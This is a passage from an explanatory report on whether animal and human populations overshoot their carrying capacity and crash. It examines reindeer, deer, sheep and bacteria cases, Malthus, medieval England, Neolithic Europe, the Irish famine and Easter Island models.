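St. Paul is an imperfect control because it lies almost four degrees of latitude further south. Reindeer had stripped its lichens too, but the island had far fewer animals. The herd reached about 700 in 1962 and lost about 40 per cent the next winter, leaving roughly four reindeer per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St. Matthew. If the lichens were gone on both islands and only the more crowded herd died out, the number of reindeer competing for the remaining food probably contributed to the die-off.

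The claim could still hold if an ice storm hit only St. Matthew. Nobody was there to record one, and Miller and colleagues accept that no one will ever know whether it happened.

Grazing and snow could also have made each other's effects worse. In winter the reindeer could feed only where the wind kept the ground clear or nearly clear of snow, and they had already destroyed most of the lichen in those places. Sedges and grasses had spread into the gaps, which is why Miller and colleagues think there was plenty of food overall. But the stomach remains that Klein found among the skeletons suggest that by the end the reindeer could get no plant in any quantity except crowberry, a low evergreen shrub.

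Klein returned to the question some four decades later with two climatologists, Martha Shulski and John Walsh. They concluded that deep, hard-crusted snow had cut the reindeer off from food that was already depleted. Klein and Shulski similarly wrote in 2009 that extreme weather "exacerbated" a die-off that followed overgrazing. Overgrazing and weather together fit the evidence better than weather alone. The winter explains why almost every reindeer died at once. Miller and colleagues agree that the herd would have declined eventually, though they think it would have taken years.

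The St. Matthew case therefore passes the tests of size, drawdown and deaths, but only partly passes the causal test.

### The slower decline on St. Paul

A similar reindeer herd on St. Paul collapsed without a single catastrophic winter. At its peak in 1938, the herd numbered just over 2,000, at least three times the recommended number for the island. By late 1942, as Klein and Shulski recount, a visiting biologist found the lichens "practically gone" and saw none in the stomachs of the dead reindeer he examined. The herd declined for 12 years, slowly at first, and by 1951 two animals remained.

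Hunger seems a likelier cause here than in the St. Matthew crash, because the decline began when the herd was at its largest and lasted for years, and the lichens disappeared as it went on. But hunger doesn't easily explain the end of the decline. From 1947 the herd lost 68 per cent of its animals a year for three years, starting from only 2.2 per square kilometre. At that density, each animal should have had more to eat than before. Miller and colleagues blame snow and ice, which biologists had long known to be dangerous on the island.

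Later events support them. In 1951 people released 31 more reindeer on St. Paul, and within 11 years there were about 700, although the lichens had not recovered. An island stripped of lichen could therefore feed several hundred reindeer for at least a while, presumably on grasses, sedges and other green plants. It seems unlikely, then, that the first herd dwindled to two for lack of food alone. The island's carrying capacity (K) is also less likely to have fallen to nothing than the lichen figures might suggest.

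St. Paul supports premise 1 better than the other island case does, because its early decline closely fits the exhaustion of a food stock. It is also less dramatic, so someone using it to predict human numbers would expect a long decline rather than a sudden crash.

### The deer of the Kaibab Plateau

The mule deer of the Kaibab Plateau, on the north rim of the Grand Canyon, were once the standard example of an irruption on the mainland. In 1906 Theodore Roosevelt made the plateau part of a game preserve. Government trappers then killed thousands of predators, including the last wolves, and ranchers kept far fewer sheep and cattle there. In the usual telling, the deer increased from 4,000 in 1906 to 100,000 in 1924 and exhausted their food, and 60 per cent of them died over the next two winters, which were harsh.

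Leopold thought the killing of wolves and cougars had set off the boom, and that the deer had then damaged the plants badly enough to lower the plateau's carrying capacity. Nautilus' *What the Deer Are Telling Us* retells the story with the same figures and quotes his line comparing a herd's fear of wolves with a mountain's fear of deer.

Caughley checked where the figures came from. Botzler (2020) explains in *Kaibab Plateau deer disaster* that estimates for 1924 ranged from 30,000 to 100,000, and none of them rested on a proper survey. The 60 per cent loss came from one visitor, who thought the herd had fallen from 50,000 to 20,000, and later writers applied his percentage to the highest estimate of the peak. The forest supervisor, the only person who estimated the herd every year, reported about 30,000 deer each year from 1923 to 1929, through the supposed crash. Caughley also thought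 a change in food or habitat was a more likely cause of the boom than the loss of predators, and the removal of livestock would have been such a change.

After criticism of this kind in the 1970s, the Kaibab story almost disappeared from teaching. Binkley, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *Bringing Back the Kaibab Deer Story*, tested it without relying on deer counts. Aspen makes up most of what the deer browse in summer. If there had been far too many deer in the 1920s, they would have eaten nearly all the young aspens, and hardly any trees of that age would be standing today. The team dated aspens by their rings and found about a tenth as many from the 1920s as expected. Aspens from 1953 to 1962 were also scarce, and the deer had boomed again just before then.

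The trees are good evidence that the deer were eating far more than the plateau could replace, but tree rings record browsing, not deaths, and cannot distinguish 30,000 animals from 100,000. Botzler accepts that some deer starved and that the population declined, but considers the size, timing and causes of the decline unclear. The Kaibab deer pass the test of drawdown and probably the test of size, but nobody knows how large the dieback was or how much of it to blame on the winters. The Kaibab crash is in dispute, whereas on St. Matthew, which people often mention alongside it, the crash is certain and the dispute is over its cause.

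### The sheep that keep crashing

The Soay sheep of Hirta, the main island of St. Kilda, breed so fast that crowding does not limit their numbers in time to prevent a crash. The population has crashed repeatedly and has always recovered. Grass grows quickly in summer but almost stops growing in winter, when the sheep live on their own fat and the grass left from autumn. A few hundred sheep seldom exhaust this grass before spring, but a much larger population can run out in late winter. How many sheep then die depends heavily on the weather, because wet and windy days make them lose heat and burn fat faster.

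Two studies have separated these effects. *Noise and Determinism in Synchronized Sheep Dynamics* (Grenfell and colleagues, 1998) compared 40 years of counts from Hirta with counts from Boreray, a nearby island. Sheep cannot cross between the islands, yet the two populations rose and fell closely together, most likely because they shared the same weather. The counts also fitted a model in which the population grows steadily below a certain size but changes erratically above it, when bad weather can cause a crash.

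*Age, Sex, Density, Winter Weather, and Population Crashes in Soay Sheep* (Coulson and colleagues, 2001) shows that age and sex also matter: lambs, males and old sheep are the most vulnerable in a crowded, stormy winter, and ewes in their prime are the least. Two populations of the same size can therefore fare very differently in the same weather if one has more vulnerable animals. This also helps to explain the quick recoveries, because a large share of the sheep left after a crash are prime ewes, and most of them have lambs the next spring.

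The sheep crashes meet the tests of size and deaths, and are caused by a mixture of crowding and weather. But the sheep deplete only one winter's grass, which grows back by summer, so Hirta can support as many sheep after a crash as before it. By contrast, the St. Matthew reindeer took 19 years to destroy forage that would need many decades to regrow.

The sheep on Hirta also make carrying capacity harder to define. If the island could bring 1,500 sheep through a mild winter but only 700 through a rough one, the number it could support *indefinitely* would be nearer 700, since rough winters are bound to come. By that standard the sheep are in overshoot in most good years, and the storms that kill the excess are part of the environment that determines carrying capacity. The same reasoning somewhat weakens the argument that weather, not overshoot, killed the reindeer of St. Matthew. But the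 winter of 1963–64 was the worst in at least 20 years, and a herd small enough to survive any conceivable winter might be very small.

### Bacteria that poison their own medium

Some populations destroy themselves while they still have food. Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological Suicide in Microbes*, grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a liquid containing glucose and other nutrients. The bacteria release acid as they feed. Within a day they had lowered the liquid's pH from 7, which is neutral, to about 4, which is too acidic for them, and they had all died. When the liquid contained more buffer, a chemical that soaks up acid, the bacteria survived.

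Every cell adds to the acid, so a dense population is more likely to kill itself than a sparse one. Conditions that helped the bacteria grow could therefore wipe them out, and antibiotics and other harmful substances could save them by holding their numbers down. When the researchers moved part of a culture into fresh liquid each day, some populations swung between high and low numbers. A wide variety of other microbes poison themselves in the same way.

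The stock here is the liquid's capacity to absorb acid, which the bacteria use up. This is the only case that passes all four tests outright. The buffered cultures differed only in the size of this stock, so they provide the comparison that St. Matthew lacks. Even so, the experiment shows only that overshoot *can* end in extinction, and a flask is the most favourable place for that to happen, because nothing replenishes the buffer and neither the acid nor the bacteria can leave.

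### How much of premise 1 survives

| Case | Too large for the yearly yield? | Measured drawdown? | Fall through deaths? | Did the drawdown cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Matthew reindeer | Yes | Yes, lichens | Yes | Partly, with a record winter |
| St. Paul reindeer | Yes | Yes, lichens | Yes | Probably, except near the end |
| Bathurst Island caribou | No sign of it | No | Yes | No, snow and ice did |
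| Kaibab deer | Probably | Yes, young aspens | Some, number unknown | Unclear |
| Soay sheep | Yes, in winter | Only one winter's grass | Yes | Partly, with the weather |
| *Paenibacillus* | Yes | Yes, buffer | Yes | Yes |

Premise 1, that animal populations that overshoot crash, is false as a general rule. The St. Paul herd was in overshoot by any reasonable measure and took 12 years to die back. Klein himself listed introduced reindeer that seemed to have avoided a large die-off, on the Aleutian islands of Atka and Umnak and on South Georgia in the South Atlantic, where the herd had levelled off at about 4,000. The records from the Aleutians are poor, all three places have milder winters than St. Matthew, and nobody has shown that those herds ever exceeded carrying capacity. Still, St. Matthew may not be typical, since it became famous because its herd crashed so badly.

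The two Bering Sea herds are good evidence for a narrower claim. When animals cannot leave, depend on food that regrows very slowly, and keep breeding after they outnumber what it can support, deaths will probably bring their numbers down, and most of those deaths may come in one bad season. Each condition matters. The red deer of Rum escaped a crash because their births fell early, and Klein thought that reindeer and caribou elsewhere usually avoid ruining their range because they migrate and wolves hunt them.

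The narrower claim also changes what the analogy can predict. On St. Paul, overshoot alone led to a decline that lasted more than a decade. A crash as sudden as the one on St. Matthew required both overshoot and an extreme winter, and the lichen plots and body weights from 1963 could not be used to predict when that winter would come.

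## Malthus and overshoot in farming societies before industry

Farmers ought to be a better guide to humanity than reindeer, because they can plan, store grain and choose when to marry. Writers who expect farming societies to overshoot often appeal to Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist. But Malthus mainly described populations that live permanently close to the limit of their food supply. There is much better evidence for this than for overshoot, in which a population exceeds the limit and then dies back.

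### Malthus's argument

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows geometrically, doubling again and again in the same number of years. He argued that food grows at best arithmetically, by the same amount in each period.

Malthus took his doubling time from the northern states of America, where land was plentiful and the population had doubled every 25 years or less for a century and a half. That is about 2.8 per cent a year. For food, he made a guess that he meant to be generous. He supposed that Britain's annual harvest could grow every 25 years by an amount equal to the current harvest. In his sixth edition, of 1826, he calculated the result for a Britain that started with 11 million people and just enough food for them. After a century of unchecked growth, there would be 176 million people and food for 55 million.

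Food need not grow in exactly this way for the argument to work, as long as harvests on a fixed area of land cannot keep doubling every 25 years, which is surely true.

Something must therefore slow the growth long before 121 million people have nothing to eat. Malthus called anything that slows growth a check. Positive checks raise the death rate, and he listed hard labour, poverty, disease, war and famine among them. Preventive checks lower the birth rate, mainly because people who doubt they can support a family put off marrying. He thought lack of food was the ultimate check everywhere but seldom killed people directly except in famines.

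In 1798 Malthus classed every check on population as either misery or vice. In the second edition, of 1803, he added "moral restraint", which meant delaying marriage and remaining chaste, and he hoped this would soften some of his harshest conclusions. He also thought that checks on births and checks through early death vary inversely, so that a healthy country where people marry late will have fewer early deaths. He therefore did not think that deaths alone had to keep the population within its food supply.

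### A trap is not an overshoot

Malthus described what economists call the Malthusian trap, in which population growth absorbs every gain in output, so living standards stay low. In another of his examples, a country that can comfortably feed 11 million people grows to 11.5 million. Wages fall, food prices rise, and the poor put off marrying, which slows population growth. Meanwhile, cheap labour leads farmers to hire more workers, plough new land and manure the old. Once food production catches up, the poor live tolerably again and marry earlier, and the cycle repeats.

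Malthus called this an oscillation, but it is mostly the comfort of the poor that rises and falls, while the population keeps growing, more slowly in the bad years. He wrote that "population can never actually increase beyond the lowest nourishment capable of supporting it". This rules out overshoot, because he was not considering people who live off a stock of resources.

Malthus came closest to predicting a crash in the 1798 edition, where he imagined famine cutting the population to the level of its food "with one mighty blow" if disease and war had not already done so. Even then, the land could feed as many people as before.

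A population in a Malthusian trap can stay at its limit for centuries without overshooting it. Premise 2, that human societies have overshot and died back, requires evidence of something more, such as a stock of resources that people ran down or a delay before they felt the shortage. Evidence that farmers were poor because they were numerous does not establish either.

### Denser but not richer

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put the trap into equations and tested it on countries as they were in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. In their model, each worker's income is

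y = (AX/L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on land. More workers on the same land means less for each. Everyone spends a fixed share γ of their income on raising children, and each child costs ρ, so each adult raises γy/ρ children. The model gives each child a single parent, so the population holds steady when this number is one, and that happens when income equals ρ/γ.

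Technology does not appear in that expression, so it has no effect on income in the long run. It does affect the steady population, which is (γ/ρ)^(1/α) × AX. If α is one half and technology suddenly doubles, income jumps by 41 per cent. The population then grows by 41 per cent in the first generation, 19 per cent in the second and 9 per cent in the third. It eventually doubles, and income returns to its original level. The population approaches its new limit from below and never exceeds it.

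If this is right, countries with better land and technology should have had denser populations in the past, but not richer ones. Nobody measured technology in 1500, so Ashraf and Galor estimated it from the number of years since people in each territory had taken up farming, because the earliest farmers had had the longest to develop writing, metalwork and cities. They took population figures for 147 countries from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and income figures for only 31 from the economist Angus Maddison. They controlled for continent, latitude, and access to the sea and rivers.

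Among those 31 countries, a 1 per cent longer history of farming was associated with 1.34 per cent higher population density in 1500, but only 0.16 per cent higher income, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Land that was 1 per cent more productive was associated with 0.58 per cent higher density and 0.04 per cent higher income. The results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar.

The income estimate is imprecise because the sample has so few countries, and its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.4 per cent. Ashraf and Galor also worried that Maddison might have guessed his income figures with Malthus in mind, and they ran several checks. In one that gave more weight to more populous countries, the estimate for 1500 rose to 0.28 per cent, but it was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

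The population figures are a bigger problem. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, shows that for most countries before 1500 they are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones admitted that for north-west Africa there was nothing on which to base a calculation before the nineteenth century. They gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. Many of their figures are for whole regions, which Ashraf and Galor divided among modern countries by assuming an equal density throughout each region. Ashraf and Galor got the figures for about three quarters of their countries in the Americas this way.

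The most serious problem for Ashraf and Galor's test is that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assigned larger populations to places with advanced farming, then a link between advanced farming and density partly reflects their own assumption. Guinnane did not rerun this test, but he did rerun a study on the spread of the potato, and its main result vanished when he dropped the African countries that its economists had created by dividing regions.

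The evidence is better for England, where wage records and reasonable population estimates go back to the thirteenth century. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares the two by decade from 1250. Between 1300 and 1450 the population halved and real wages rose substantially. By 1600 the population had recovered and wages had fallen. In 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, as one would expect if farmers had not become more productive. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

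But population responded very slowly to higher incomes. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that even doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population would have taken more than a hundred years to regain half of what it had lost. Wages could therefore stay well above subsistence for centuries.

### A limit that arrives without warning

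A society that felt crowding only at the last moment might be in serious trouble before it could respond, even if its land were undamaged. Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) simulated this in *The Invisible Cliff* for farmers who settle an empty valley. Each year, the model calculates how much food the available workers can grow and compares it with what everyone needs. Births and deaths stay at their most favourable rates until there is too little food, when births fall and deaths rise.

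In the main example, 20 people settle on 1,000 hectares that could at first yield three times what they need. The population grows by about 1.8 per cent a year for 346 years, and nobody goes hungry. Then food runs short. Within about 50 years, growth has almost stopped, people are eating two thirds of a full diet, and life expectancy has dropped from 45 years to 30. The share of children who survive to age five falls from 77 to 65 per cent.

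The change is sudden because the population doubles about every 39 years. Food first runs short at roughly 8,800 people. One lifetime earlier, the valley had fewer than half as many people and plenty of spare land. The harvest per person has been shrinking all along, but families do not notice while it exceeds what they can eat.

Healthier populations have less time to react and end up hungrier, as the simulations with different starting life expectancies show:

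| Life expectancy in times of plenty | Years of plenty | Years from first hunger until growth stops | Final population | Share of a full diet | Final life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,204 | 65 | 10,441 | 85% | 26.8 |
| 45 | 346 | 51 | 13,509 | 67% | 30.0 |
| 60 | 237 | 48 | 16,075 | 56% | 34.0 |

Puleston and colleagues conclude that a society would have little chance of building terraces or irrigation canals in time, and they think the shock might bring down a government. Their model could therefore explain a societal collapse, but it isn't a model of overshoot, because the population levels off and stays there indefinitely, on land as productive as ever. As this report uses the term, the valley's carrying capacity (K) is 13,509 people, though life at that level is miserable.

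The model also leaves out the response that Malthus thought distinctively human, in which labourers put off marrying because they expect to be poor. In the model, births fall only once people are already short of food. It also omits the economist Ester Boserup's idea that crowding makes farmers find ways to grow more. The English figures suggest a gentler slope, since population growth there responded gradually to wages.

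Puleston and colleagues discuss another way farmers might die back without ruining their land. The historian Peter Turchin has found population cycles lasting 200 to 300 years in agrarian states, and argues that rapid growth eventually weakens the state. War, disorder and neglected public works then drive the population down, and recovery starts once order returns. In that case, crowding would cause a dieback without any drawdown.

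### England, the famine and the plague

England around 1300 looks like a good candidate for overshoot, because it was crowded and lost at least half its people within a few generations. Its peak population is uncertain. *English medieval population* traces the lowest well-known estimate, about 3.7 million, to work that Josiah Russell published in 1948. Later estimates range from about 4.25 million to 6 million. Wages were near their lowest in the medieval record, and grain made up more than four fifths of the food lords gave their farm servants. Measured by population against yearly yield, England was at least close to its limit.

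The evidence for drawdown is much weaker. The historian Michael Postan argued that farmers had ploughed up poor land, kept too few animals to manure it, and exhausted the soil. Yields did fall on some estates of the bishops of Winchester, but Bruce Campbell later found farms in crowded eastern Norfolk that kept their yields high. Wages are also evidence against lasting damage. In 1630 England supported about as many people as in 1300, at about the same wage, and with farming no more productive. Worn-out soil might have recovered during a century and a half of lower population, but in that case the damage had not permanently lowered K.

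Heavy rain then ruined the harvests of 1315 and 1316, and perhaps a tenth of the population died by 1317. Many of the dead had probably been so poor that one bad year was enough to starve them, so the famine is good evidence that the country was living near its limit. Judging whether it had exceeded that limit depends partly on what happened next, which historians dispute. *The Preplague Population of England*, published online by Cambridge University Press in 2014, sets out two positions. In one, the population kept rising gently until plague arrived in 1348. In the other, it peaked in about 1315 and the famine began a decline. A continuing decline that plague could not explain would be the best English evidence for overshoot.

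The Black Death is poor evidence of overshoot. The plague came from outside, and it killed people in thinly settled Norway as well as in crowded England. Hunger may have made some of its victims frailer, but it can hardly account for the lasting fall in population. A population that dies back because it has outgrown its land should stop shrinking once the land can feed it. By the late 1370s England had only about 2.25 million people, and in 1450 it still had about half as many as in 1300, although wages were high and there was plenty of land. Repeated outbreaks of plague can explain this, but overshoot can't unless the land had also been ruined, in which case the survivors would not have been so well off.

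England therefore meets the test of deaths and probably the test of size, but the plague, which killed far more people than the famine did, fails the causal test.

### Boom and bust among Europe's first farmers

Europe's first farmers left no censuses, so archaeologists estimate their numbers from radiocarbon dates. More people leave behind more charcoal, bones and seeds, so a region probably had more inhabitants in centuries with many dated remains than in centuries with few. Each date covers a range of possible years, and adding up the ranges for a whole region gives a curve that should rise and fall roughly as the population did.

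Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, drew such curves for central and north-western Europe between 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. They compared them with simulated curves for a population that grew smoothly, and found that in most regions farming had brought a boom and then a bust. The busts did not match changes in climate. Shennan and colleagues suggested that the causes lay within the farming societies, but called this speculative.

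Downey, Haas and Shennan (2016), in *European Neolithic societies showed early warning signals of population collapse*, looked for warning signs before the busts. Ecologists expect a system that is losing its ability to recover to fluctuate more widely and take longer to settle after each disturbance. In seven of the nine regions, the radiocarbon curves showed both patterns before the bust. Farmers running down their soil might have caused this, but so might worsening disputes over land. The signals come from the same curves as the busts, so any fault in the curves would affect both.

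Counts of radiocarbon dates can misrepresent past population. Old remains decay, and archaeologists do not date every period equally. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean, but radiocarbon dating becomes less systematic in the later centuries it covers. The amount of radiocarbon in the atmosphere also varied, which can bunch dates together into false peaks. Shennan's team used simulations to allow for this, but no simulation can correct for all the choices people make about where to dig.

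A "bust" may not mean that the population fell. In *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability*, one apparent bust is a pause in growth that looks like a decline only after the researchers subtract the long-term upward trend.

The best check on the radiocarbon curves is independent evidence. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* compares them with cemeteries, since a growing population buries a larger share of young people. The graves confirm the boom. They also show a dip beginning about 1,200 years after farming arrived, but there are too few skeletons to rule out chance. Counts of settlements support the busts more firmly. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes villages that grew for several generations and then shrank or emptied, usually within a few hundred years of the first farmers'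 arrival. According to *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, pollen shows that forest grew back there between 2900 and 2500 BC, as it did in Europe after the Black Death, presumably because people had abandoned their fields. But farmers had lived in the Paris Basin for more than two thousand years by then, so this was not the bust that followed the first boom.

Some of the busts were probably real, but their cause is still unknown. *Multicentennial cycles* links them to solar activity and the stability of the climate, contrary to what Shennan's team found. The simulations in *Explaining population booms and busts* could not reproduce the size and timing of the busts from climate alone, but could when crowding led groups to fight. Disease is another possible cause. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (Seersholm et al., 2024) reports plague bacteria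 in about one in six of the Scandinavian farmers tested.

The invisible cliff doesn't fit well either, because regional populations mostly grew by less than 0.5 per cent a year. In Puleston and colleagues' simulations, a population growing at about that rate takes 1,200 years to fill its land, and then loses only about three years of life expectancy.

The Neolithic record lacks the evidence needed for most of the four tests. Nobody knows how close these farmers were to the limit of their land, and no regional population curve has a matching record of exhausted soil. The curves also don't show whether people died or moved away. These are still the most promising farming cases for premise 2, because the pattern recurs in many regions, but they support only a suspicion of overshoot.

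### Ireland and the potato

Ireland is the best-documented case, and the question is whether the famine of 1845–52 killed so many people because the country was overpopulated. In *Why Ireland Starved* (1983), the economic historian Joel Mokyr reasoned that if crowding had made Ireland poor, counties with more people for their land should have had lower incomes. He compared the 32 counties just before the famine, found no reliable link, and concluded that Ireland had not been overpopulated in any useful sense.

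Patrick McGregor's *Demographic Pressure and the Irish Famine* (1989) disputed the result, and with only 32 counties, reasonable choices of measurement can affect it. Average income may also be the wrong measure. Two counties can be equally poor in an ordinary year, but if one lives on oats and potatoes and the other on potatoes alone, only the second starves when the potatoes fail.

Ireland's potato crops failed because blight arrived in 1845, destroyed most of the crop in 1846 and returned in force in 1848. The same disease attacked potatoes across north-western Europe. Belgium had about 140 people per square kilometre and Ireland fewer than 100, but tens of thousands died in Belgium and about a million in Ireland. Belgians ate far fewer potatoes and had more industry, so they were better able to buy other food. Population density did not determine how many people died.

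A follower of Malthus could answer that the Irish poor ate little but potatoes because of crowding. An acre of potatoes feeds more people than an acre of grain, so families could live on very small plots only by growing potatoes. This is plausible, and it would make population growth one of the causes of the famine. But growth would have contributed by making the food supply fragile, not by using it up. The potatoes grew every year until the blight arrived. In the equation K = Y/c, the blight suddenly cut the yield, Y, so a population that had been within the limit, K, was now far above it.

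The government's response also affected how many died. In the summer of 1847, state soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. Ministers closed them that autumn and left relief to workhouses and local taxes, which the poorest districts could not pay. People went on dying in large numbers for several more years. Having fed so many people, the state could have prevented many of the later deaths, whereas nobody could have brought food to the reindeer of St. Matthew Island.

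### What premise 2 gains

None of these three cases is a clear example of a society that used up a stock and then died back as a result. Disease caused most of the deaths in England directly, and most of those in Ireland by destroying the staple crop. The cause in Neolithic Europe is unsettled. The farming record therefore provides little support for Premise 2, and Malthus is a poor source for it because his argument was about poverty.

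The record does support the weaker claim that people who live near the limit of their food supply have little in reserve when a harvest fails. The English famine of 1315–17 is the best example. Crowding is therefore a concern even where nothing is running out, but the number of deaths depends on the shock and on how governments respond, so it can't be predicted from population size alone.

These cases are also not strong evidence against overshoot. Medieval and Neolithic farmers lived mainly on each year's harvest. They could run down their soil and woodland, but they had nothing like the coal and oil on which Catton's argument rests. A fairer test of premise 2 needs a society that visibly consumed a stock it could not replace.

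## Easter Island: deforestation and the disputed population collapse

Palm forest covered much of Easter Island when Polynesian voyagers settled there, but only a few scattered trees remained when Dutch ships arrived in 1722, a loss the islanders could not reverse. Most recent research suggests that, despite the deforestation, the islanders went through no large dieback before Europeans came. Catton treated the island as proof that people crash as animals do, and it has since become the most famous human example of overshoot.

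The island, which its people call Rapa Nui, covers 164 square kilometres, about half the area of St. Matthew. It is hard to farm. Marshall explains in *What really happened on Easter Island?* (2026) that it gets less rain than most of Polynesia, at unpredictable times, and that the nearest inhabited island is 1,900 kilometres away.

### The collapse story and its evidence

The historian Clive Ponting told the story of Easter Island's collapse in *A Green History of the World* (1991), as did the pollen specialist John Flenley and the archaeologist Paul Bahn in *Easter Island, Earth Island* (1992). Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) made it famous. Versions vary, but *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual outline. In this account, the islanders multiplied to about 15,000, stripped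 the island of trees and killed off much of its wildlife, while carving and raising giant stone statues. Resources then ran short. In the 1600s famine and war broke out, perhaps with cannibalism, and carving stopped abruptly. Europeans in the 1700s found between 1,500 and 3,000 people. If these figures are right, the population had fallen by at least 80 per cent.

Diamond argued that small, dry, cool and remote islands lose their forests most easily, and that Easter Island was all of these, so he did not think the islanders had been unusually reckless. He also saw the island as a miniature of the Earth, because its people had nowhere to flee and nobody to ask for help.

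*The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (Brander and Taylor, 1998) reviewed what archaeologists then believed about the island's collapse. The evidence was much better for some steps in the story than for others, and strongest for the loss of the forest. Pollen in radiocarbon-dated sediment cores showed a large palm forest at the time of settlement, a smaller one by about 900 and none by about 1400. For hunger, archaeologists pointed to fish bones, which are plentiful in early deposits and scarcer later, as expected if people had run out of timber for canoes. For war, they pointed to stone blades called *mataa*, which look like spearheads and first appear around 1500. At about the same time, many islanders moved into caves and fortified dwellings.

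The evidence for the peak population was the weakest, because nobody counted the islanders before 1722. Most experts favoured a peak of about 10,000, within a range of 7,000 to 20,000. One argument for a peak far above 3,000 was that 3,000 people seemed too few to move the larger statues, some of which weigh more than 80 tons. That argument depends on how the islanders moved them. Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals* describes the work of the archaeologist Carl Lipo, who thinks that teams with ropes walked the statues along upright, which would have taken fewer people and less timber than dragging them on sleds.

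The evidence for war can also be interpreted differently. In 2016 Lipo and colleagues compared the outlines of more than 400 *mataa* and concluded that the shapes varied too much for purpose-made weapons. The toppled statues, which visitors often attribute to civil war, fell too late to support the story of a war before European contact. Many were still standing in 1722, when the Dutch saw people lighting fires and bowing in front of them. Almost all were down by the time James Cook landed in 1774. An archaeologist writing in the anthropology magazine *Sapiens* suggests that the warfare in the islanders' traditions may also date from this later period.

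Brander and Taylor put the start of the population decline at around 1400, whereas the conventional date is now about 1680.

### Brander and Taylor's model

Polynesians cleared forest on nearly every island they settled, but few of those islands are known for a collapse. Brander and Taylor tried to explain the difference with two linked equations like Caughley's, one for the resource and one for the people who live on it:

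dS/dt = rS(1 − S/M) − αβLS

dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS)

S is the stock of forest and soil, which Brander and Taylor treat as one resource, and L is the number of people. The first equation is logistic regrowth minus the harvest. In the second, the population grows faster when each person harvests more and shrinks when each person harvests too little. M is the largest stock the island can hold. (Brander and Taylor call it K, but K also stands for carrying capacity, which is a number of people.) All rates are per decade.

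| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Regrowth rate of a small stock | 0.04 |
| M | Largest possible stock, and its size at settlement | 12,000 |
| α | Share of the stock that one full-time harvester takes | 0.00001 |
| β | Share of all labour that goes into harvesting | 0.4 |
| b − d | Births minus deaths if there were no harvest | −0.1 |
| φ | Effect of each person's harvest on population growth | 4 |
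| L at the start | Settlers | 40 |

The model reaches equilibrium when both the population and the stock stay constant. Births match deaths when φαβS equals 0.1. Since φαβ is 0.000016, that happens at a stock of 0.1/0.000016, or 6,250, about 52 per cent of the original. Regrowth matches the harvest when L equals (r/αβ)(1 − S/M), which is 10,000 × (1 − 6,250/12,000), or about 4,800 people. In the model, this population is the island's carrying capacity (K).

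In Brander and Taylor's model, the population overshoots what the island can support. When the settlers land, the resource stock is full and the population grows by 9.2 per cent a decade, a little under 1 per cent a year. The settlers barely affect the stock for the first 300 years. About 900 years after the landing, the population reaches some 10,000, twice as many as the island can support. The population then falls, while the stock shrinks for another 250 years or so to a little under 40 per cent of its original size. Brander and Taylor assumed that people landed in about AD 400, so the stock reaches its low near 1500, when *mataa* appear in the archaeological record. The model gives a population of 3,800 in 1722, when visitors estimated 3,000, and 3,400 in 1774, when Cook estimated 2,000.

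### Why a slow-growing palm matters

The overshoot depends on r, the regrowth rate. Each islander takes 0.0004 per cent of the stock in a decade, so 10,000 people take 4 per cent. That is the forest's maximum regrowth rate, so the stock must shrink, however small it already is. Nobody goes hungry at first, because the population keeps growing until the stock has fallen to 6,250, and by then there are about 10,000 people to feed. The shortage goes unnoticed while there is still enough forest to use, as it did on St. Matthew while there was still lichen to eat.

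Brander and Taylor reran the model with r at 0.35 and everything else unchanged. The resting stock is still 6,250, because r does not affect the balance of births and deaths, but it now supports about 41,900 people. The forest replaces most of what each generation takes, so the stock shrinks only as fast as the population grows, and population growth slows early enough to prevent a large overshoot. The population peaks at 42,245, less than 1 per cent above its resting point. Even with r at 0.15 or 0.2, the fall would be too small for archaeologists to notice.

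Brander and Taylor chose the two growth rates to represent two kinds of palm. Easter Island's palm was either the Chilean wine palm, which takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, or a close relative. The coconut and Fiji fan palms that grow on warmer Polynesian islands take seven to ten. Converting years to first fruit into a growth rate, r, for a whole landscape of trees and soil is guesswork, and Brander and Taylor call their conversion "plausible but very rough".

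If an island's full stock, M, were below 6,250, people could never harvest enough for births to match deaths, and the settlers would die out. Brander and Taylor suggest this could explain why 12 "mystery islands" where Polynesians had once lived were empty when Europeans found them.

They also explained why sensible people might not have saved the forest. Even when depletion was fastest, the stock shrank by no more than 5 per cent in a typical adult lifetime of about 30 years, so the islanders may not have noticed. Anyone who planted a palm would probably have died before it bore fruit. Dalton, Coats and Taylor, in *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, describe how later economists added conflict, institutions and new technology to the model to see whether these would make the cycle milder or more severe.

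Brander and Taylor's model shows that a population can overshoot without a winter, blight or invader causing it. But it is weak evidence that this happened on Easter Island. Brander and Taylor chose parameter values that would roughly reproduce the history archaeologists then accepted, so the match is not an independent test. The model also differs from that history in an important way, because it predicts that the forest recovers when in fact the palm died out.

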